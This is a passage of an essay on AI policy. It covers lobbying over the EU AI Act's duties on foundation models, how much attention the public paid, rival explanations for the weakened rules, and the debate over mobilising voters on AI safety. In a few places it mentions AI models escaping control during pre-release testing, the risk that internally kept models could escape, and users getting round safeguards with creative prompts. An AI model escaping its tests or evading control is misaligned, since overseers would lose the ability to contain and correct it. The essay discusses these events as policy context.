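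How well companies did also depends on when the outcome is judged. At the third draft, they seemed to be winning easily. By the final Code they had a mixed result, and by October 2026 two of them were answering formal questions about incidents that had made headlines around the world. Implementation takes years, so an accident can bring public attention back to rules that had received little since their adoption.

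Public attention may still come too late to change what the rules cover. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Microsoft had asked for this exemption in 2023, and it also protects university researchers. Constantin reports that lawyers now argue it puts the escapes during testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, an exemption that the public never noticed will protect the companies involved in the year's most publicised AI incidents. The Code's signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage systemic risks during development too, but the Code cannot extend the law.

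## Measures of public attention to the AI Act, and the rival explanations

Whether the fight over the AI Act's duties on model-makers was quiet depends on what a researcher counts, because people can read about AI every day without hearing of the Act, and can know about the Act without having heard of those duties. By the summer of 2023, AI was a major news story across Europe. The Act got much less coverage, and the duties on model-makers seem to have interested mainly specialists.

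### How ChatGPT changed the debate

*Towards the Politicization of Artificial Intelligence in the EU?* (Poseliuzhna, 2023) describes low public interest in AI from 2017 to 2021, when the Commission prepared and published its proposal for the AI Act. Interest grew in 2022 and jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) reports more Google searches for ChatGPT than for Taylor Swift, a comparison used because Google publishes only relative search volumes.

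Newspapers were already writing more about AI before that, according to several studies that *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) cites. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of debate articles in Swedish newspapers, cites research finding that coverage of generative AI came in bursts around technical breakthroughs and policy debates.

Poseliuzhna treats an issue as politicised when it becomes more visible, more groups take part and opinions divide. AI had become more visible and attracted more groups, but opinion had not split into opposing camps. National parliaments took up AI late and with little controversy, and migration and the pandemic mattered more to them. A French or German minister who changed position on foundation models in 2023 had little reason to fear the opposition would campaign on it.

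Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes a September 2025 Swiss newspaper interview in which Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, recalls "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios" after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned in a speech that AI might lead to human extinction. Mazzini says that, with the Commission's and the Parliament's terms ending in 2024, everyone wanted to pass a law fast and tell people, "We are regulating this for you." If he is right, politicians thought voters cared whether there was a law, but they may not have expected voters to check its clauses.

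The release of ChatGPT is a poor natural experiment on public attention because it changed several things at once. It put AI in the news, showed legislators that a general-purpose model could be powerful and unpredictable, and made building models look like an industry that every large country needed. Attention and fear of the technology both favoured stricter rules, while the hope of a new industry favoured lighter ones. The Snowden leaks were a better test of how attention affected the GDPR, because they raised attention to privacy without making data companies more valuable to European governments.

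### Newspaper and search counts for the Act

Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez (2026), in *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, searched four large Spanish news sites for items that mentioned the Act between January 2020 and August 2024. They found 306, or about 1.4 per site per month. Coverage was heavier in some weeks, and most of the items probably appeared after ChatGPT's release. Even so, a regular reader of one of these sites could easily have missed the law for months at a time.

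They then coded nearly 4,000 passages by subject. Biometric technology, such as face recognition, came up in 206 passages, corporate lobbying in 79 and digital rights campaigning in 62. Lobbying and campaigning rarely appeared in the same story, so readers seldom saw companies' requests alongside critics' responses. One of the four sites, El Español, mentioned no digital rights groups. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez conclude that the coverage seemed aimed more at politicians, experts and interested organisations than at the people the Act is meant to protect.

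The argument over AI models reached the general press early enough for readers to object. On 28 November 2023, ten days after France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper, El Diario published criticism of a "very diluted approach" that required the "absolute minimum" of companies.

Spain may not be typical, as it chaired the Council during the decisive months and had no model-maker as prominent as Mistral. Crum's *The Politicization of the EU's AI Act* compares coverage in one leading newspaper each from Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland to see whether it varies with the size of a country's AI industry. The conference abstract gives no counts, but it also raises the question of whether newspapers present the Act as Europe against foreign technology companies or as a choice between the interests of different Europeans. This matters as much as the volume of coverage, because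 a French reader who sees the dispute as Mistral against Silicon Valley may follow it closely and want weaker rules.

Search data suggest that interest in the Act rose late. *Global AI regulation*, a blog post by the audience research company Pulsar, reports that Google searches for the Act were 609% higher in March 2024 than in April 2023, or about seven times as high. Parliament gave its final approval that March, three months after negotiators had settled the duties on models. The comparison does not show how many people searched, so the number may still have been small. Pulsar also found that nearly 30% of the online conversation about the Act came from the technology industry and about 18% from EU policymakers and technology lawyers, so people with a professional interest accounted for almost half of it.

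Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the details of the December 2023 deal stayed unclear for weeks, so even people who looked it up at the time would have had trouble learning what it said about AI models.

Search data are harder to interpret for the Code of Practice. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high through 1 August and dropped back the next day. The final Code, published on 10 July, cannot have caused a rise that began five weeks earlier, and interest in a news story rarely fades overnight. The abrupt start and finish look more like automated searches or a change in Google's data than public interest, although nobody in the discussion established the cause.

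### What voters called important

In October and November 2023, when the talks over foundation models were deadlocked, interviewers for the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 100* (2023) asked people in all 27 member states to name the two most important issues facing the EU. Immigration and the war in Ukraine came first, with 28% each. Neither AI nor digital policy is among the fifteen issues listed in the results, which go down to pensions at 3%, or among the fifteen in the national results, which include housing and education.

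AI was still missing from the list in the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), based on interviews from March and April. The closest item was threats to democracy, for example through information manipulation, at 10%. In the European Parliament's *EU-wide survey* of 2025, the year of the Code, the leading answers on what the Parliament should put first were the cost of living (41%), defence (34%) and poverty (31%).

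These lists are less conclusive than they look because the pollsters choose the options. The war in Ukraine went straight to joint first place in autumn 2023 because they had added it as an option. If they did not offer AI, its absence partly reflects their choice as well as the public's concerns. They would probably have added AI if many people had been raising it, but a low score would be better evidence of low public attention than no score.

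Direct questions about AI produce very different numbers. In a 2026 survey, 80% of Europeans agreed that the development of AI needs careful regulation to ensure safety, even if this constrains developers, according to the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026). Only 15% preferred development without restrictions, according to the health technology site HTN's report on the same survey, and 79% said digital policy should be a high or very high priority for the EU. In Wlezien's terms, these answers show voters' positions on AI, whereas the lists of main concerns are at least an attempt to measure how much weight voters give the issue.

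HTN also reports that 74% want the EU to support European companies in developing European-owned AI tools. Since 80% want careful regulation, at least half of the respondents must want both. In November 2023, the French and German governments were arguing that Europe could not have both, but the survey had no question about which one respondents would give up.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

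The duties may have shrunk because the public paid little attention, because governments wanted to protect a national company, or because governments heard a good argument. Each explanation should produce a different pattern of changes. The table lists these predictions, with the actual events in the last row.

| | When positions should change | Where | Which duties should weaken | Who should gain |
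|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low salience** | When fewer people are watching | Closed talks and expert committees | Technical ones that outsiders rarely follow | Companies with staff and access |
| **Hopes for national champions** | When a promising national company appears | National governments, then the Council | Those that would burden that company | That company and others of its size |
| **Geopolitics and competitiveness** | When Europe seems to be falling behind, or a foreign government applies pressure | Commission and Council | Costly duties of every kind | European business in general, or American companies |
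| **Persuasion on the merits** | When new evidence or arguments appear | Wherever officials study them | Unworkable or badly aimed ones | No particular group |
| **Division among firms and states** | When a coalition forms or breaks up | Wherever one side can block the law | Those without an organised defender | The more united side |
| **What happened** | Stricter until June 2023, looser that autumn | Closed talks, after three governments objected | Risk, bias and registration duties for most models | Makers of models below the threshold, but also authors and publishers |

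### Low salience

Low salience can explain why the duties shrank in a trilogue, out of public view, but not the timing, because public interest in AI had not faded by then. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, the day before the non-paper circulated, and the struggle over his return was front-page news for days. Pulsar quotes a 21 November post by the law professor Nicolas Petit, who thought the affair showed how competition can defeat self-regulation and asked negotiators not to "botch the details" of the Act. France, Germany and Italy were proposing something close to self-regulation that same week, so headlines about AI were evidently not enough to restrain them.

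A defender of the theory can reply that the headlines were about Altman, and that people who followed them learned nothing about the clause on foundation models. The Spanish figures support this reply, but it makes the Parliament's behaviour harder to explain. Its members toughened their text in June 2023 as attention to AI rose, although voters knew no more about Article 28b than they later did about the non-paper. If general attention to AI explains the June vote, it should also have restrained the governments in November.

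The institutions themselves may explain the difference. Members of the Parliament voted in public a year before an election, while ministers and diplomats negotiated in private. The Parliament also tends to take strict positions even when the public is paying little attention, as it did on ePrivacy in 2017. Without ChatGPT, it might still have adopted something like Article 28b, though probably later.

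Campaigners and newspapers cared far more about the AI Act's rules on police use of face recognition than about its rules on model evaluation. The Parliament had voted to ban remote biometric identification in most cases. According to *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), member states led by France got that ban weakened too, and also obtained an exemption for national security. This is only indirect evidence against Culpepper, because the main winners were police forces and interior ministries rather than companies. But it shows that governments could get their way in these talks on a subject that people were following.

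Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, argues that technical experts and industry groups made the Act with few opportunities for ordinary citizens to take part. His main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithmic system that wrongly marked families as fraudsters and illegally took nationality into account. One mother had to repay €30,000 and came to rely on food banks. The scandal is among Europe's best-known cases of harm from an algorithm, but it involved a government using a system built for one purpose. Even a scandal of that size would therefore direct public anger at the Act's high-risk rules and leave the duties on general-purpose models unchanged.

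### Hopes for national champions

France's change of position between 2022 and 2023 fits this explanation well, because Mistral was founded in between. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) concludes that France, Germany and Italy opposed the rules essentially to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha. It describes governments as calculating the burden an EU law will place on them at home and then trying to write their own preferences into the law.

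Mistral's structural power was unusual because governments normally defer to companies that already provide jobs and investment, such as the carmakers in Hungary. In the autumn of 2023 Mistral was only a few months old. It had three founders from Google and Meta and, by early 2024, a valuation of €2 billion, according to Jacobin (2024). Its power came from what ministers hoped it would become, and power of that kind can grow or disappear within weeks.

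The computing threshold suited Mistral almost perfectly. Its first model, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb for training computation, it would have reached the threshold only with

10^25 / (6 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^14 tokens

When the negotiators lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 floating-point operations, they brought in OpenAI's GPT-4 but not the only model Mistral had released. Mistral's model would have reached the lower threshold only if it had been trained on 240 trillion tokens, about fifteen times what Meta later used for Llama 3.1. The result would have suited a government that wanted to protect its national company while agreeing to regulate the American leaders.

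France did not hide its position either. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes President Macron as lobbying openly for exemptions for open-source providers such as Mistral. Politicians seldom advertise a concession to business that they expect voters to punish. Macron seems to have thought that defending a French technology company would do him no political harm and might even be popular, as the later 74% figure suggests. In that case, more publicity would not have stopped him. This is closer to Iversen and Soskice's account than to Culpepper's. In Iversen and Soskice's account, governments back advanced industries because the voters they need want growth.

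Italy and Germany fit less neatly. Italy signed the non-paper even though it had no model-maker of similar fame. In *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a master's thesis on the French and German positions, Haziyev (2025) finds that France wanted European champions and less dependence on foreign technology, while Germany was more concerned with managing risk and making responsibilities clear in law. Germany could have supported lighter rules for models because it wanted responsibility to fall on the companies that put AI to risky uses. Aleph Alpha's meetings with ministers show that the company had access, but they do not rule out this motive.

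### Geopolitics and competitiveness

There were good reasons to worry about Europe's position. Csernatoni cites figures from the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. In 2023, investors put $8 billion of venture capital into AI in the EU, $15 billion in China and $68 billion in the United States. Only 11% of EU companies used AI.

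However, those gaps and American pressure both existed well before November 2023. Poseliuzhna reports that in September 2022 the US government sent the Czech chair of the Council a non-paper suggesting that the Act leave out general-purpose AI. Three months later, the Council kept its section on such systems. Mistral, a small French company with a friendly government, asked for much the same thing in 2023. It had far less power behind it than the United States did, but it seems to have had more influence on this clause.

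If concern about competitiveness had driven the December 2023 deal, it should also have led to broad cuts. But the high-risk rules, which are the most expensive for ordinary European businesses, largely survived, although companies gained some freedom to decide that a system was not high-risk. Competitiveness explains later events much better. According to Silicon Continent, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules in September 2025, and two months later the Commission proposed to delay those rules. American pressure had also grown by then, but these later developments can't explain a deal made in 2023.

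### Persuasion on the merits

Critics of the Act have a good argument that the Parliament's text was a mistake and that softening it corrected the mistake. The Commission had designed the law around the purpose of each AI system. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished text, without the careful separate process that Mazzini thinks it needed. Article 28b covered every foundation model, however small. A few engineers who released a modest model for free would have had to set up a quality management system, check their data for bias and publicly register the model's risks. The text would also have required "appropriate" interpretability at a time when nobody could reliably explain why a large language model gave a particular answer.

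On this view, the final Act is better. It puts the risk duties on the most capable models, whose failure could do the most damage, and leaves smaller models to the rules on high-risk uses. It also puts less burden on an industry that Europe badly needs. American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three, according to Silicon Continent. Someone who accepts this view would support the softer text even if no one had lobbied for it.

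The charge that the Act was written in haste is only partly right. The French draft of spring 2022 already put duties on general-purpose systems, and the Council had nearly finished its own version when ChatGPT came out. The softer text was also rushed, as negotiators moved the threshold by a factor of ten in under three weeks and finished after a 36-hour session. Silicon Continent concedes that haste cannot explain the high-risk rules, which predate ChatGPT and which it dislikes even more.

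There is also a reasonable case for duties on models of all sizes. Gstrein and colleagues point out that people can use creative prompts to get round a provider's safeguards, and that many popular language models are biased when they answer political questions. On competitiveness, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports from interviews with companies that the AI Act itself is not their main obstacle, and that they struggle most where it overlaps with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices and financial services. Those interviews took place after the cuts, so they are not evidence of how companies would have coped with Article 28b.

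Even if the critics are right, governments did not necessarily change their minds because of the argument. The case for regulating only uses was as old as the Commission's proposal, and France rejected it in its own draft before adopting it in the non-paper. The argument had hardly changed in between, but France now had its own AI developer, Mistral. Persuasion is more plausible for the Parliament's negotiators, who accepted separate tiers before the non-paper and had heard the case for them from safety organisations as well as companies.

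Negotiators also were not always swayed by good arguments, since they kept a version of the self-assessment clause for high-risk systems that the Parliament's own legal service had criticised. Outside testing is a similar reason for caution. Negotiators left it optional, but the experts who drafted the Code asked for it less than two years later. Methods may have improved by then, or people who did not depend on companies for advice may have judged the question differently.

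Whether a policy is right is a separate question from whether some people had privileged access to the policymakers. A minister who hears mainly from one company may still make the right decision, but the danger is that the company would have given the same advice just as confidently if it had been wrong.

Ruschemeier (2026), in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, questions whether persuasion can be independent of corporate power at all. Large technology companies publish so much of the research on AI, and have such an advantage in computing power and staff, that regulators depend on them for basic knowledge. Ruschemeier calls this "epistemic capture", but accepts that geopolitics and shifting political majorities also contributed to Europe's recent deregulation. The idea is useful but hard to test, because any official who agrees with an industry paper can look captured. Comparing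 officials' decisions with independent experts' recommendations, as one can with outside testing, could show whether the claim is wrong.

Wang concludes that the dispute was about which risk mattered more. Some officials worried about a harmful model, and others about a Europe without models of its own. Test results could not settle that disagreement. A minister who moved from the first view to the second might honestly say they had been persuaded, while a critic could attribute the same change to structural power.

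### Division among firms and states

That leaves the question of why binding duties survived when France, Germany and Italy opposed them. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, and blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population, so they needed just one ally to stop the Act. But they could not dictate its terms, because the Parliament also had to agree, and its negotiators refused to leave the most powerful models to voluntary promises.

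Each side could block a deal but not dictate its terms, and both wanted a law before the European elections. A compromise was therefore likely with or without lobbying, and the final Act is roughly the compromise one would expect. Haziyev similarly attributes the tiers to French and German differences over how far the rules should reach.

Companies also disagreed with each other. The Spanish newspapers portrayed IBM as supporting risk-based regulation, and Meta and OpenAI as opposing the Act. LAION, a German nonprofit that supports open-source AI, lobbied for goals that partly overlapped with Mistral's. The copyright duties grew because authors and publishers wanted them as much as technology companies opposed them. These divisions explain better than any of the other accounts why some clauses became stricter while others were cut back in the same negotiation.

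It explains the timing less well, because it takes each government's position as given and so does not explain why France changed sides. Hopes for Mistral explain that much better. Low salience may help to explain why the change did the French government so little political damage at home, though Macron's openness suggests he was not relying on low public attention.

The survival of the duties also limits the claim that industry captured the process. If companies and their governments had controlled it, the Commission would not be able to fine OpenAI or Mistral over a systemic-risk model today. A plausible reason the duties survived, based on Mazzini's recollection, is that politicians who wanted to tell voters they had regulated AI needed a law with real obligations. It mattered little to that message whether the obligations covered every model or only the largest.

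## Practitioners' arguments for and against raising public attention

Many people who work on AI policy want voters to pay more attention to it, because they think companies win when few people are watching. Others expect public attention to make the rules worse. Both camps include people who want safety rules for the most advanced models. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how politics works.

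### The case for mobilising voters

Advocates of mobilisation argue that business wins policy fights with money when the public isn't paying attention, but that votes decide the outcome when it is. They add that companies can return to weaken a rule after it has passed, so voters need a lasting organisation rather than a burst of anger.

Advocates often cite Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but the government refused and has since extended it, which advocates credit to broad support for protecting children. Colorado's AI Act had no comparable public support, and the state replaced it after two years, although lawsuits also played a part.

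Kuperman (2026) argues in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* that Congress neglects even popular measures when members' seats are not at risk. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it was still illegal under federal law when he wrote in April 2026. Since 1999, more Americans have wanted to end the embargo on Cuba than to keep it. Regulators did not ban chrysotile, a form of asbestos that causes cancer, until 2024.

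These examples show that public support alone may not get a policy passed, but they don't show that adding a campaign would. An organised movement has campaigned to legalise marijuana since the 1970s, and it has won in many states but not in Congress.

Kuperman wants the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz to run for president. One reader objected that persuading mainstream politicians might work better than replacing them. In the reader's hypothetical example, whoever wins the presidency has a 10% chance of accepting a treaty on AI, while a candidate who already supports one has a 1% chance of winning. Kuperman replied that the two plans support each other. He thinks most politicians will not care about AI risk until they see that voters do.

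Culpepper makes a more general argument that democracy corrects itself through the media. Reporters do not necessarily cover the most important issues, but they want scoops, so even a newspaper owned by a large corporation has a reason to expose a deal between a company and a minister.

He worries that this correction fails when people on opposite political sides follow different news. He thinks democracy is in greater danger when people each hear their own version of reality than when there is a loud argument that everyone can hear.

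This problem may be smaller for AI than for most subjects. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But people can share a worry without having heard the same news, and a scandal would still have to reach both groups.

### Leicht's case for settling exact rules out of view

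Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, makes the opposite case in *Seductive Salience* (2026). He expects AI to become a major political issue, but doubts that voters will then judge AI policy on its merits. AI's effects are hard to trace in the economy, so people will blame it for unemployment whatever its cause. Politicians will use it to make points they already wanted to make about corporations, culture or President Trump. Support for a safety rule could then depend more on inflation than on anything AI systems do.

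He accepts that some policies need public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution if AI destroys jobs. He also thinks pressure is good at blocking policies, because people who agree on little else can all oppose the same bill. The coalition against the ban on state AI laws began to divide once it had to say what the law should be. The campaigns against ACTA and SOPA also fit this pattern. But public anger can help create policy as well, as it did with the GDPR and the American consumer finance bureau.

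Leicht thinks safety rules for the most advanced models need more precision, because a slightly wrong rule can have the opposite of its intended effect. For example, strict limits on releasing models may lead companies to keep their best models for internal use, where the models could still escape control or be stolen. He therefore wants negotiators to settle such rules before politicians take up the issue.

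When public attention is unavoidable, he thinks policy experts should prepare good proposals in advance. For instance, they could persuade politicians who worry about jobs to call for higher corporate income taxes instead of a narrow tax on AI use. He thinks the two demands would be equally effective politically.

His earlier essay, *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025), argues that popular movements find it hard to change their demands. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could count deaths. Nobody can observe the risk of an AI catastrophe falling, so a movement's members may see a change of demands as betrayal. Leicht gives a training threshold of 10^25 operations as an example of a demand that would now be unworkable.

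That example also counts against closed negotiations, because the EU put the same threshold into law after a trilogue and has kept it. However, the Commission may be able to change a threshold more easily than a movement can change a slogan.

In an interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht gives another example of officials making imprecise policy. After the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the American government, officials focused their response too narrowly on cyberattacks. Giving defenders early access to a model helps them repair software, but would do much less against a model that can design new pathogens. Leicht blames the government's failure to build up expertise beforehand. If he is right, precise policy depends at least as much on expertise as on a lack of publicity.

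He also fears that organisers will discredit existing public support. Senators took the opposition to the ban on state AI laws seriously because it seemed spontaneous, and they could have dismissed it if they had been able to trace it to paid organisers. Extreme activists could also harm the reputation of moderate groups. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist. The campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but the incident raised doubts about building a protest movement at all. Leicht prefers narrow groups that can speak for a particular constituency, such as artists or young people.

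### His answer to the democratic objection

Keeping a subject quiet denies voters a say in it for a time, and Leicht writes that this troubles him. But he argues that elected politicians have some right to try to work out a solution during their term, after which voters can judge the result. He would give American policymakers at least until the run-up to the 2028 presidential election, and regards this as delaying public participation rather than preventing it.

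But voters can judge only what they hear about, and few will learn what a quiet deal left out. Those who do must weigh it at an election against taxes, immigration and everything else the government did. The answer is weaker still in the EU, where voters cannot remove the officials who write guidelines. Decisions made in the meantime may also be hard to reverse. The AI Act's exemption for testing before release drew almost no public interest until models escaped from their tests more than two years after the deal.

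### Whether quiet talks are fair when both sides have money

Leicht does not think industry would dominate these talks. He rejects the comparison with tobacco, where small charities fought a rich industry. He argues that "a well-funded ecosystem" now produces good proposals and that there are reasonable policymakers to hear them. Supporters of regulation have less money than the companies, but he thinks their organisations in Washington and the prospect of public anger make up for it.

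According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the AI safety movement over the past decade. But the field is still small. In 2025, Stephen McAleese counted about 500 people worldwide in its non-technical organisations, fewer than the number of companies and associations that lobby on technology in Brussels alone.

Research on lobbying partly supports Leicht. In Washington, business and citizen groups were about equally likely to succeed when they opposed each other. In Brussels, a large staff seemed to help any kind of group when media attention was low. The Future Society, a well-connected safety organisation, got much of what it wanted from the closed talks on the AI Act.

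Rights groups got much less. Quiet talks can therefore be fairly balanced between AI companies and safety organisations but still leave out other people, such as job applicants who face biased software. Having more experts would not remove companies' structural power either. A French minister who hoped Mistral would grow could have heard both sides equally and still chosen lighter rules.

Leicht's plan also depends on someone being willing to raise public attention. He warns companies that if they refuse to compromise now, advocates will turn to the public and the companies will get worse rules later. That threat would be less believable if every advocate followed his advice to keep the subject quiet. He could reply that politicians will take up AI anyway, in which case companies have reason to compromise whatever advocates do.

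### Whether anyone can steer attention

Public attention to AI helps a rule on model testing only if some of that attention is on the rule itself. Leicht told ChinaTalk that people who worry about jobs have little reason to object if companies keep developing powerful models internally, as long as those models do not replace workers. A coalition of everyone who dislikes AI could therefore demand measures that do not improve safety.

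In *A political movement will save us from extinction* (2026), the founder of the campaign group Sapiens First argues that a populist movement is coming regardless and that reformers should work with it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that familiar worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could lead people to take larger dangers seriously.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, reject this indirect route. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that there may be no time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to extinction. It adds that years of warnings about problems such as chatbot-assisted bioterrorism do not seem to have achieved anything that would prevent extinction.

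Campaign groups can buy an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the British group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator got 1.6 million. But a view does not show that the viewer will act or vote differently.

Better evidence on action comes from a randomised trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On the trial's scale of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, a far larger share than in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. But a person who signs because of a data centre's water use may never support a rule on model evaluation, and the trial did not test whether concern about the first leads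 to support for the second.

Public attention may be easier to direct when a campaign has a specific target. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* credits films including *Blackfish* (2013) and *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) with mobilising the public. *Blackfish* was about killer whales at SeaWorld, and the company stopped breeding them in 2016. *An Inconvenient Truth* was about climate change, and the main American climate bill of the following years failed in the Senate. *Blackfish* viewers knew which company to boycott, which may have helped, but the two demands differed so much in cost that the films cannot explain the whole difference in outcome.

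Hardly anyone has tried to build a broad coalition on AI safety. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) complains that, until recently, PauseAI was the only organisation its author knew of that had done this. Leicht's prediction that a movement would lose its focus is therefore based mostly on movements for other causes.

The GDPR and California's privacy law suggest that campaigners can use public attention they did not create if they already have a measure under way when a scandal breaks.

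### Remedies that do not depend on attention

Political interest in AI safety can disappear quickly. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, notes that Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023 had become the AI Action Summit by 2025. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she recommends preparing proposals for when concern next rises and, until then, pursuing measures that also serve other goals. One such measure is improving governments' own ability to understand AI, which appeals to ministers who care mainly about innovation or national security.

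Some evidence suggests that in-house staff reduce dependence on business. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that American state legislators with fewer resources were more likely to copy bills written by ALEC, a business-backed organisation. The finding is a correlation, but it fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free labour for legislators. The AI Act's Code of Practice also suggests this, since its independent drafters restored outside testing that legislators had made optional. Governments would have to pay enough to keep such staff, because AI companies want to hire the same people.

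Public funding for opposing experts also has some support. Many American states pay an official advocate to represent households when regulators set electricity prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller found in 2014 that regulators allowed electricity companies lower rates of return in states with such an advocate. States that create one may already be less friendly to the companies, so the advocate may not account for the whole difference. The EU has given grants to Finance Watch, a group founded in 2011 to counter the financial lobby. Relying on such grants makes a group vulnerable to the politicians who control them.

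Balancing the seats on a drafting group can help only if the group is free to discuss the important issues, and the Dutch Peters Committee was not. The number of seats each side holds can also matter. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of a few ethicists on the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, wrote in 2019 that industry representatives and others had insisted on deleting the phrase "red lines" from its ethics guidelines. An even split of seats could still have left the ethicists outvoted, because "civil society" and "academia" include people with very different aims.

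Lobbying registers have the weakest record as a remedy for unequal access. The Commission has published details of its senior officials' meetings since December 2014, yet NGOs still take part in only a small share of them. Disclosure has mainly helped researchers and campaigners document the imbalance.

Extending lobbying disclosure would fill the largest gap in the evidence on lobbying over the AI Act. The Council joined the EU's lobbying register in 2021, but national diplomats apply its rules only voluntarily, and mostly while their country holds the Council presidency. A useful register would also have to cover ministers' meetings in national capitals, where Mistral and Aleph Alpha had their best access.

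Governments have little reason to adopt disclosure rules when the public is paying little attention. The European Parliament extended its own disclosure rules to all members in 2023, after police investigated claims that Qatar had bribed some of them. A short period of public anger can therefore produce a rule that keeps working after voters lose interest.
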